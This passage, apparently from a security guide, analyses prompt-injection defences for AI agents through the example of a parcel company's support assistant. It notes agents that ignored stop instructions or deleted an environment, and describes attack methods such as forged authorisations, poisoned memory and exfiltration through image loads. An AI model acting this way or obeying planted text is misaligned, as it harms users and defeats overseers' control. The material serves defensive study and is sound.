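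The company could restore that chance by asking an employee to approve each action. Anthropic originally did this in Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that users approved about 93 percent of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Still, an employee probably reads the fortieth refund request of the day less closely than the first.

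### Actions nobody can reverse

The company can correct a wrong answer about opening hours, and someone misled by a summary can still read the original email. At the third stage, the company might recover a mistaken refund from a real customer but is unlikely to recover one from a thief, and it can't recall an email that disclosed forty home addresses to a stranger. Other tool calls, such as looking up a parcel or saving a draft, do no lasting harm. The premise therefore applies only to some tools, and a developer can go through the list and mark them.

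Agents have caused damage without an attacker. Futurism reports that errors by Amazon's in-house coding tool, including deleting an entire coding environment, caused at least two outages at the company's cloud business in 2025. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an experimental agent control of her computer, and it nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. An attacker who steered either agent through planted text could have done the same damage.

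The damage can also be difficult to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

The size of the possible loss determines how good a detector has to be. Suppose a successful attack costs the company $20 at the second stage, mostly in an employee's time, and $20,000 at the third. If the company faces equally many attacks at both stages and wants the same expected loss, the third-stage detector can miss only a thousandth as many. If 95 percent recall is enough at the second stage, the third needs 99.995 percent. By the rule of thumb for small error rates, supporting such a claim would take a test of about 60,000 attacks with no misses, and the test would not measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt. The company could also reduce the $20,000 loss, for instance with a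 fixed limit on refunds, and then an ordinary detector might be good enough.

### Mistakes that carry forward

A planted sentence stays in the model's context for the rest of the task. Suppose that in the second round the assistant reads and believes an email falsely saying that a customer has moved and changed banks. The assistant then sends the refund to the new account and the confirmation to the new address. Each call is consistent with the earlier ones, so a check that examines only the latest call may miss the attack.

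At the second stage, the effect of a planted instruction depends on how the assistant summarises the emails. If it summarises each email separately, the instruction can distort only one summary. If it summarises the day's 200 emails together, an instruction in one email can change what staff read about the other 199.

The effects of a mistake can also last beyond the task, because many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic expects more attacks that plant instructions in this memory, since the agent reloads them every time it starts. Another danger is that an agent may delegate reading to a helper agent and then trust the helper's report more than it would trust the original text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among the four ways that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

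Anthropic's staff came across a version of this by accident when they pasted a working attack into the company's internal chat to discuss it. A colleague mentioned that some of the company's agents read that chat, and they then added a marker to the discussion to notice if an agent picked up the text.

A longer task helps the defender as well as the attacker, because each further step is another chance for the model to refuse or for a check on tool calls to flag a problem. The attacker benefits most from length when the model accepts a false belief that makes all the later steps look normal.

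### False alarms per task

All four premises call for a detector that misses fewer attacks. The loop also calls for one that raises fewer false alarms, because they add up over a task's items as they do over the segments of a long email. With independent errors and a false positive rate of f, the chance of at least one in n items is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 percent, a harmless task that reads 30 tool results has a 26 percent chance of an interruption.

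| False positive rate per item | 5 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The middle row matches Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model-based classifier decides which commands can run without asking the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks roughly 0.4 percent of harmless commands and lets through about 17 percent of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. It checks commands instead of tool results, but the arithmetic is the same, so a harmless task with 30 commands would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one block.

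If the parcel company wanted to interrupt at most one in 100 harmless tasks with 30 results each, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.03 percent per result. To support a claim that it had achieved this rate, it would need to test around 9,000 harmless results without a false alarm.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who writes "ignore my previous message" may have her words quoted back in every later reply, so the detector might flag five results in her task and none in the next fifty tasks. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of results would interrupt between 1 percent of tasks, if it always flagged either all the results in a task or none, and 30 percent, if it never flagged two results in the same task. The company can find the actual figure only by running whole tasks.

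An interruption is more disruptive if the application halts the task than if it drops one of 30 emails. Raising the detector's threshold would make interruptions rarer but let more attacks through, and each of those attacks is likely to do more harm than one on the chatbot did.

### The lethal trifecta

One well-known rule of thumb is based on what an agent can do instead of how well a detector works. Willison calls it the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, fetch the data and send it to the stranger.

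An agent can communicate externally without an email tool. Any tool that requests a web address can send data to the owner of that address, and so can a reply that loads an image or offers the user a link. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent the data out.

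People who assemble their own set of tools have no vendor to protect them. Willison therefore worries about MCP, which encourages users to combine tools from different makers, none of whom knows what else the agent can do. Even a single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server could read public comments by strangers, open private projects and publish text.

The parcel company's first assistant has none of the trifecta's three elements, apart from the customer's own messages, and its third has all of them. The second is harder to classify. It reads strangers' emails, and the mailbox is full of customers' private details, but it has no tool for sending anything. However, if the page where staff read its summaries loads images from the web, those details can leak through the image requests, and the company has completed the trifecta without connecting any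 tools.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A stranger who tricks the assistant into sending him a refund steals money, and no private data leaves the company. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that the trifecta doesn't cover such cases, and he welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session:

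- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a bank balance or a file. A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three properties. Meta intends the rule to apply until models or detectors can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection.

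| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| Access that counts | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Actions that count | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing anything |
| When all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, or supervise the agent |

Under the rule, the parcel company has three options. It could give up A and let the assistant read mail only from known senders, which would defeat the purpose of a support address. It could give up B by disconnecting the assistant from customer records and the refund system. Or it could restrict C, so that the assistant drafts refunds and replies and an employee approves them. Meta's example of a travel assistant uses this last option and asks the user to confirm every booking and payment. Meta also warns that a user may confirm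 without looking, so this option has the same weakness that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

Meta's diagram originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison later objected that an agent with A and C can do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, for example inside an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the refund system falls under B as well as C. His reading answers the objection, but it leaves the developer to judge which systems matter, and a developer who thinks B covers only private data will get it wrong.

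Meta's limit applies to a session, which starts with a fresh context. An agent can also switch properties partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Memory complicates the limit because it can carry untrustworthy text from one session to the next. If an agent reads strangers' emails and writes a note in one session, then reads that note before issuing refunds in the next, the company would have to count its own notes as untrustworthy input.

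Neither rule depends on recognising an attack, so rewording it does not help an attacker get past them. Both make the assistant less useful to the company, and they do not prevent every harm. Meta, for example, excludes false statements in an agent's answers, which are the main danger at the second stage.

### How often models resist

The strongest objection to the four-premise argument is that models now refuse most planted instructions, so few attacks need a detector to stop them. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on one attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. Opus 4.5 did far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, with attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt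 injections better than rivals*.

Agents are particularly exposed to prompt injection in web browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios are a fair sample, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

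If the parcel company receives 2,000 emails a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack, it faces 730 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than one attack a year would succeed on average, even without a detector.

Other published rates are much higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 percent of direct attacks in chat succeeded, compared with 3.77 percent of indirect attacks on agents, on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. At 3.77 percent, about 27 of the company's 730 attacks would succeed each year. A detector with 80 percent recall would reduce that to between five and six if it caught successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones.

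The same model can also resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 percent. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on about 7 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2 percent with safeguards, while attacks in a browser succeeded about 31 percent of the time before safeguards. Anthropic explains that a browser agent can do many things, such as fill in forms and download files, and an attacker can exploit any of them.

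Averages also hide differences between targets. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99 percent of the time, but the observed rate was 63 percent. Attacks must therefore have nearly always failed against some targets and succeeded early against others. The parcel company can't tell from an average which kind of target its refund task would be.

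The choice of attack matters too. Dingeto and Leeney found a 32 percent success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, far above Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7. They made five attempts per scenario, but that doesn't explain most of the gap, because across all eight models almost two-thirds of the successful attacks worked the first time. Differences between the models, the scoring and the pre-selected scenarios may explain some of it. But a model that is good at refusing open commands could still be bad at noticing a quiet change to a report's recipient.

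Safeguards around the model do help. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old ones and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The company tested its own product, but the small effect of the old safeguards suggests that adding a detector does not necessarily make a large difference.

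Two incidents at Anthropic suggest why resistance and detection may not be enough. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, including text to paste into Claude Code. The text led the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic calls this a direct injection because the instructions came in the user's own message, although it was indirect in the sense that the attacker was not the user. To the model and any classifier, the request looked like the user's own.

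In the other case, an outside party reported that a malicious file could lead Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to copy a user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter let the files through, as designed, because they were going to Anthropic's own service, which the product must reach. Anthropic now restricts such traffic to the user's own session. The company concludes from both cases that developers should first limit what an agent can reach, and then try to influence what the model does.

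### Attacks in the wild

Even a mediocre defence might be enough if hardly anyone plants instructions. In April 2026, Google published a study of how often planted instructions occur on public web pages. The researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. They searched for typical attack phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand.

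Most of the initial matches were harmless, since people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. The planted instructions that remained were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, guidance for those summaries, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete its user's files. Google found little sophistication in either group and thinks many were experiments by the owners of individual websites. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying count, so the increase could represent many new pages or only a few.

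The method would have missed the attack that worries the parcel company most. A polite request for customers' addresses contains none of the phrases the researchers searched for. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. An attacker who emails the company's support address chooses the target and the moment, instead of planting an instruction on a web page and waiting for an agent to visit.

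There is also less evidence of real thefts than evidence that theft is possible. Dingeto and Leeney cite a 2025 case in which the security company Aim Labs showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user doing anything. That case and the four attacks in July 2026 were all researchers' disclosures. Criminals may be catching up. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools to target AI agents.

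If attacks on the parcel company were rarer, false alarms would matter more relative to missed attacks. If it received seven attacks a year instead of 730 and its model followed 3.77 percent of them, it could expect about one successful attack every four years. Interrupting a quarter of its harmless tasks to prevent that would make sense only if a single successful attack could seriously harm the company.

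## When an instruction in data is an attack

To calculate recall, someone must first label each test item as an attack or as harmless. For much of the parcel company's mail, the text alone isn't enough to decide the label. *SoK* (2026), a paper that catalogues forms of prompt injection, defines prompt injection partly by the attacker's aim. The attacker constructs the text so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction and violates the application's policy or the user's original intent. From a single email, a detector may be unable to tell what the author intended or what the user wanted.

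### Five hard cases

In each of these invented cases, an employee is using the third-stage assistant.

- Refund request: the employee asks for a summary of new complaints, and one customer's email asks for her shipping fee back.
- Invoice address: the employee asks the assistant to send this month's invoices. A packaging supplier, which the company bills for returned pallets, has written that its invoice should go to a new email address.
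- Help page: the employee asks how to answer a claim for a lost parcel, and a help page tells staff to escalate claims above $200 to a manager.
- Checklist: the employee attaches a document from a partner depot and tells the assistant to do what it says.
- False claim: the employee asks the assistant to refund everyone whose parcel is lost. One email states, wrongly, that the depot has confirmed a loss. It contains no request.

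Researchers and detector makers use at least four definitions of an attack:

- Any instruction: the text reaches the model as data and contains an instruction.
- Known technique: the text uses a recognised method of overriding the model's earlier instructions.
- Departure from the task: the text contains an instruction that conflicts with what the user asked for.
- Broken norm: the text brings about a flow of information, or an action, that violates the norms of its context.

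| Case | Any instruction | Known technique | Departure from the task | Broken norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | Attack | No attack | Attack only if the assistant pays | Attack only if the assistant pays |
| Invoice address | Attack | No attack | No attack | Depends on who wrote it |
| Help page | Attack | No attack | No attack | No attack, if staff wrote it |
| Checklist | Attack | No attack | No attack, read literally | Depends on what the employee may delegate |
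| False claim | No attack | No attack | No attack | Attack |

### Any instruction

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing detectors treat any instruction in data as malicious. In the paper's example, a writing assistant's grammar tool returns advice such as "simplify complex sentences", which is an instruction but also what the user wanted. This definition classifies four of the five cases at the parcel company as attacks and misses the false claim.

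*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to expose this problem. Each of its 60 tasks includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish, much as a checkout page might ask a buyer to log in first. Adding planted attacks to these tasks produces 560 test cases. Filters from ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced the share of completed tasks to almost zero.

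These tasks are designed so that a filter that removes every instruction will fail, so the result doesn't estimate how much ordinary work such a filter would ruin. It does help explain why similar filters do well on earlier benchmarks. Li and colleagues point out that those benchmarks rarely contain helpful instructions, so a detector can flag everything that looks like an instruction and lose little utility.

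The definition still works for some narrow channels. A tracking record, for example, should contain a status and a time, so an instruction there is out of place no matter who wrote it.

### Known techniques

PromptGuard 2 roughly follows the second definition, since Meta narrowed it to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) lists the main techniques in the literature, including explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, text that imitates the formatting around a message, text that mimics earlier turns of a conversation, and instructions inserted without any trick. A detector that covered the last of these would again flag every instruction.

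None of the five cases uses a trick, so a detector of this kind flags none of them. That is right for the help page but wrong for the supplier's message if a thief wrote it. In Jia and colleagues' tests on tool results from eight kinds of application, PromptGuard 2's false alarm rate rounded to 0 percent, but it missed 70 to 100 percent of the instructions that conflicted with the user's task.

Any list of attack techniques also becomes outdated. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes how the term "indirect prompt injection" has widened from text that displaces the model's original goal to include subtler manipulation of meaning and structure.

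### Departure from the task

Jia and colleagues sort texts into three classes by comparing each one with the instruction that ranks above it. For a tool result, that instruction is the user's request. A misaligned instruction is an attempt to override the task, an aligned instruction is consistent with it, and the third class contains all other texts. The same sentence can therefore change class if the user's request changes.

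Their detector uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a language model draws on earlier tokens. They found that tokens in a misaligned tool result attend less to the user's request than tokens in harmless results do, and they trained a small classifier on these attention values. On average, it missed at most 5 percent of misaligned instructions in tool results and wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the other texts. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test texts, so quirks of the dataset may have made detection easier. But on the tool-use part of a benchmark from other researchers, the detector missed no more than 3 percent.

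Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, judge the resulting action instead of the text. By their definition, an indirect prompt injection occurs when two conditions hold:

attack = (an unauthenticated source gave an instruction that led to the action) and (the action does not serve the user's objective)

An attack requires an instruction in data, but not every such instruction is an attack. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to set the oven temperature comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's objective. Similarly, a customer's refund request is harmless while the assistant only summarises it. It becomes an attack if it causes a payment that the employee using the assistant never asked for, even if the customer meant no harm.

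The invoice address is harder to judge because sending the invoice serves the employee's objective. The formula therefore detects no attack, even if a thief supplied the address. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recipe page contains an instruction about which of the user's payment cards a shopping agent should use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also write that paying with the card serves the shopping objective, and if so, their formula detects no attack.

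Narrowing the objective in the formula to sending the invoice to the real supplier would make the thief's address fail the test. But the detector would then have to establish who owns the address, which it can't do from the employee's request or the email.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao et al., 2026) compares what the agent does with and without the planted text. The record of the agent's actions and observations is τ when all tool results are benign, and τ′ when one contains an injected instruction. An injection occurs when the difference Δ(τ, τ′) is greater than zero. The paper distinguishes changes in which tools the agent calls from changes in the values it passes to them. A thief's message about the invoice changes only a value, and a genuine change of address alters the record in the same way. The comparison therefore helps only after someone has established that the message is malicious.

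The checklist causes a different problem. If the task is to do whatever the document says, no instruction in the document can depart from the task. Suppose the last item asks for a list of all customers' addresses. The employee probably didn't mean to authorise that, and may not have the right to. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes this kind of delegation among the cases that existing benchmarks leave out. Seven of the 41 defences it reviewed accounted for context-dependent tasks, but none of the five benchmarks tested such tasks.

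### Broken norms

Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, has since argued that separating instructions from data is the wrong basis for a defence. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) turn to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. In this theory, whether information may be shared depends on the norms governing that particular flow, not simply on whether the information is private or public. For example, the parcel company may give a customer's address to the driver but not to another customer.

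A norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from the disclosure of information to actions in general:

| Parameter | Question for an agent | Invoice address |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier, or someone imitating it |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the new address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | The supplier's and the parcel company's |
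| Information type | What data or action does the request concern? | An invoice, sent by email |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | A supplier's right to choose where its invoices go |

An attack often supplies a false value for one of these parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. The email's false claim that a parcel was lost works the same way, because the company refunds lost parcels.

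The definition doesn't separate attackers from people who are mistaken. A customer who misread the tracking page could send the same email in good faith, and the refund would be just as wrong. A company deciding whether to pay may not need to tell the two apart, but a tester who labels both emails as attacks is no longer measuring how well a safeguard detects attackers. Reasonable people and different organisations also disagree about the norms, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede.

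The test of detectors on this kind of attack used 4,200 generated pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. One version says that somebody has already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply, and the other says only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Meta's classifiers had to distinguish the two versions using only the email. Prompt Guard reached an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

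Prompt Guard 2 was almost certain to fail because the emails contained none of the override phrases it detects. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the task than about the classifier. A sentence claiming authorisation may be true, and a classifier cannot learn from any number of training emails whether a particular manager gave a particular approval.

### The impossibility argument

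Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use such cases to argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. They present the broad claim informally and prove a narrower theorem. It rests on four premises:

1. A norm determines whether an action is appropriate in a given state of the world. The theorem takes this norm as given.
2. The agent decides from what it observes, which consists of verified evidence and unverified information. This includes its history, its memory and the results of any checks.
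3. There are two states of the world such that the action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other.
4. In the inappropriate state, an attacker who controls only some of the inputs can make the agent observe exactly what it would observe in the appropriate state, without contradicting the verified evidence.

Since the observations are identical, the agent must act with the same probability, p, in both states. Its two possible errors then always add up to one:

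chance of acting in the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate action = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the errors therefore has a probability of 50 percent or more. If the assistant can't tell the supplier's real message from the thief's forgery, and it sends the invoice 30 percent of the time, it obeys 30 percent of forged messages and fails to act on 70 percent of real ones. An agent that always makes the same decision is certain to be wrong in one of the two states.

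The theorem shows that no policy can avoid both errors on such a pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove such a pair exists in every application. A corollary extends the result to every set of checks the agent might use, but it assumes that each set leaves at least one pair indistinguishable. They predict that such ambiguity will become more common as agents grow more autonomous.

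They also tested how easily an attacker can create misleading contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make an assistant running on the same model send a message when the user had asked only for something like a summary. It revised each email after feedback, making up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for unrevised emails from the earlier dataset. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user.

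The setup favoured the attacker. The attacking model had the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to act without asking the user first, and any email the assistant sent counted as a successful attack, even a polite acknowledgement. The result therefore supports the fourth premise for an assistant that can't check who wrote a quoted message. It doesn't show that an assistant with access to the user's sent mail would fail as often.

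#### Objections

The obvious reply to the theorem is better verification. If the company phones the supplier on a number it already has, the two states no longer look the same, so the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity as another option, but they answer that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. Their answer is convincing for an assistant with open-ended access to someone's work, but weaker for the parcel company, whose assistant performs a few kinds of action and could require a specific check for each.

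The theorem also considers one action at a time, but the agent may have another action that is appropriate in both states. It could hold the invoice and write to the supplier's old address. Holding a genuine invoice for an hour counts as an error in the theorem but does the company very little harm. Relying on another person's answer does make the agent less autonomous, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit their conclusion to fully autonomous agents.

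Some policies can still be better than others under the theorem. Suppose one in 1,000 messages about a new invoice address is a forgery, a successful forgery costs the company $20,000, and checking a message costs $5 of an employee's time. Acting on every message without checking would cost an average of $20 per message, so the company should check them all. If a forger could gain at most $20, the average cost would be two cents, and checking wouldn't be worth $5. The company still can't avoid both errors without checking, but it can choose the cheaper one.

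Another objection is that the theorem is less significant than it seems, because it isn't specific to language models. An employee who receives a perfect forgery has the same problem, and the proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the premises. The theorem is indeed more useful as a warning about what to expect from a detector than as a discovery about AI.

### Prompt injection as social engineering

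OpenAI bases its advice on the comparison with deceived employees. In December 2025 it likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information) and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, develops the comparison.

In the post, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu define an attack as instructions in external content meant to make the model do something the user didn't ask for, which is close to defining it as departure from the task. They report that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In an example from 2025, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. The email worked in half of OpenAI's tests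 with one particular user request. According to them, filters that sort inputs into attacks and ordinary text don't usually catch such emails, because recognising one is as hard as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and doesn't rely on the worker to catch every one. Other systems cap the worker's refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI therefore advises developers to ask which controls would apply to a human in the same position, and to limit the damage if manipulation succeeds.

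This advice fits the theorem well. A cap on refunds limits the company's loss whether or not the customer's claim is true, so the company doesn't need to tell true claims from false ones. The cap will also block some large refunds that customers deserve, which is the kind of error one would expect from the theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian worry more about such errors. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. A defence that cuts the agent off from all outside claims would ignore the approval even when it was real.

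OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a person. Greater intelligence would help a model recognize an attack when an email contains a clue, such as an implausible date, but not when the attack looks identical to a legitimate instruction.

The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and there are at least two reasons to use it cautiously. First, a model may give a stranger's text more authority because of its style, as Ye and colleagues found, while few employees would mistake a customer's letter for their own thoughts. Second, many companies use the same few models, so one attack may work against many of them. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reused their best emails unchanged against three other models, the emails succeeded between 63 and 93 percent of the time.

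### The context a detector needs

The detector cannot classify the invoice case without information about what the user asked for, where the text came from, and what its author has the authority to decide.

The user's request comes first because it determines which actions are under consideration. A request for a reply in an email is no reason to send one if the employee wanted only a summary. Some safeguards already use this information. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a separate judge to check whether the user's intent supports a tool call.

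A model that has the user's request may still not use it well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B their paired emails together with a user request that didn't authorise sending anything. It replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed authorisation and 50 percent of those that didn't, so the false claim explains little of the failure. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88 and 85 percent respectively.

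Requests are also often vague, and earlier exchanges can clarify them. In another of their experiments, a user gave an agent a loosely described area of responsibility, and the agent then received a message containing a request outside that area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 30 percent of cases with no history and in 7 percent after it had handled some legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36 to 25 percent.

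The source of the text distinguishes the genuine help page from an email that imitates one. Li and colleagues note that an instruction in a website's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a user's review. The application usually knows which tool fetched a text, but the tool's name identifies only the mailbox, not the email's author. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that calling a source trusted does not make its content benign or authorise every instruction in it. The same paper describes attacks split across several texts that can each look harmless, so a detector may need to see the other items in the task.

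Authority concerns what an instruction's author may decide. The supplier can choose where its own invoice goes but not where another supplier's goes. A customer can request a refund but can't approve it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models sometimes treated permission for one action as permission for another. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outsider, which the user hadn't. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

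A factual claim also has to come from a source with the authority to establish it. In the false-claim case, the employee did ask for refunds on lost parcels, and the email may really come from the customer. But what the depot confirmed is established by the depot's record, not the customer's word. Without that record, a detector can't distinguish this email from an identical one about a parcel that really is lost.

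## Checks on tool results and tool calls

Components made for agents run inside the tool-call loop. Some scan each tool result before the model reads it, and others compare each proposed tool call with the employee's request before the application runs it. The application can also give these components the request and a record of the agent's actions so far. This context is useful because an email alone doesn't show whether the employee wants an invoice sent to a new address.

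Some safeguards in production check neither tool results nor tool calls. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. It compares the user's message, and later the agent's final answer, with a description of the agent's purpose. In Uber's own benchmark, its false approval rate was 4.7 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for a general-purpose judge. But it doesn't inspect the agent's actions in between, and Pal and colleagues exclude indirect prompt injection from the attacks they consider. If the parcel company relied on this design, a planted email could trigger a refund, and the assistant's polite reply to the customer would then pass the final check.

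### Scanning tool results

The simplest way to check tool results is to run an ordinary detector, such as PromptGuard 2, on all of them. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a typical setup, in which the application replaces the entire flagged result with a short notice that it has omitted data because of a detected injection. The agent then continues its task.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the day's complaints, and the mailbox tool returns 50 emails as one result. If one contains a planted instruction and the classifier flags it, the assistant loses all 50. This stops the instruction from causing harm through the assistant, but the employee gets no summary. Someone who only wants to disrupt the company's support could do so by sending an obvious injection every morning.

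The company can limit the damage by scanning each email separately and replacing only those the classifier flags. It could also try to remove just the planted instruction. Li and colleagues describe a defence called PromptArmor, in which a judge model finds the instruction and cuts it out of the data. They expect this to preserve more of the agent's usefulness than dropping the whole text. However, the judge has to read the attacker's text to find where the instruction begins and ends.

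### OpenAI's two checkpoints

OpenAI Guardrails runs a judge before and after each tool call to compare the call or its result with the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo. If the agent calls a weather function and also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the judge flags the transfer before the application runs it. If the weather function returns the temperature and the user's bank balance, the judge flags the result.

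The judge is supposed to flag unrelated functions, harmful operations that nobody requested, and private or other unrelated data in a result. It should pass partial answers, refusals, and any reasonable step towards the goal, even a clumsy one. The items to flag don't include planted instructions, so one in a tool result counts only as unrelated data. The stranger's request for addresses may not look unrelated, because it is part of a complaint that the assistant was supposed to read. The judge has a better chance of catching the attack when the assistant tries to send the addresses to the stranger.

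OpenAI tested several models as the judge on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action or result. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6 percent of the misaligned conversations, and GPT-5 caught 99.8 percent. GPT-4.1 nano caught none, although its AUC was 0.943. This can happen if the model gives its highest confidence score to more than five of the 500 harmless conversations, because any threshold that flags a misaligned conversation then also flags those harmless ones and pushes the false positive rate above 1 percent.

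In OpenAI's example from this test, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. If most of the misaligned cases are this obvious, the high scores are weak evidence about subtler attacks, such as supplying a false invoice address, which don't need the agent to call an unrelated function.

### AlignmentCheck

Meta's AlignmentCheck examines only what the agent does. Each time the agent chooses an action, a judge model receives the user's original goal, a shortened record of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action. It writes an observation and a line of reasoning, then judges whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the user wants a summary of news about renewable energy. Searching for news is fine, but opening the user's private notes is misaligned.

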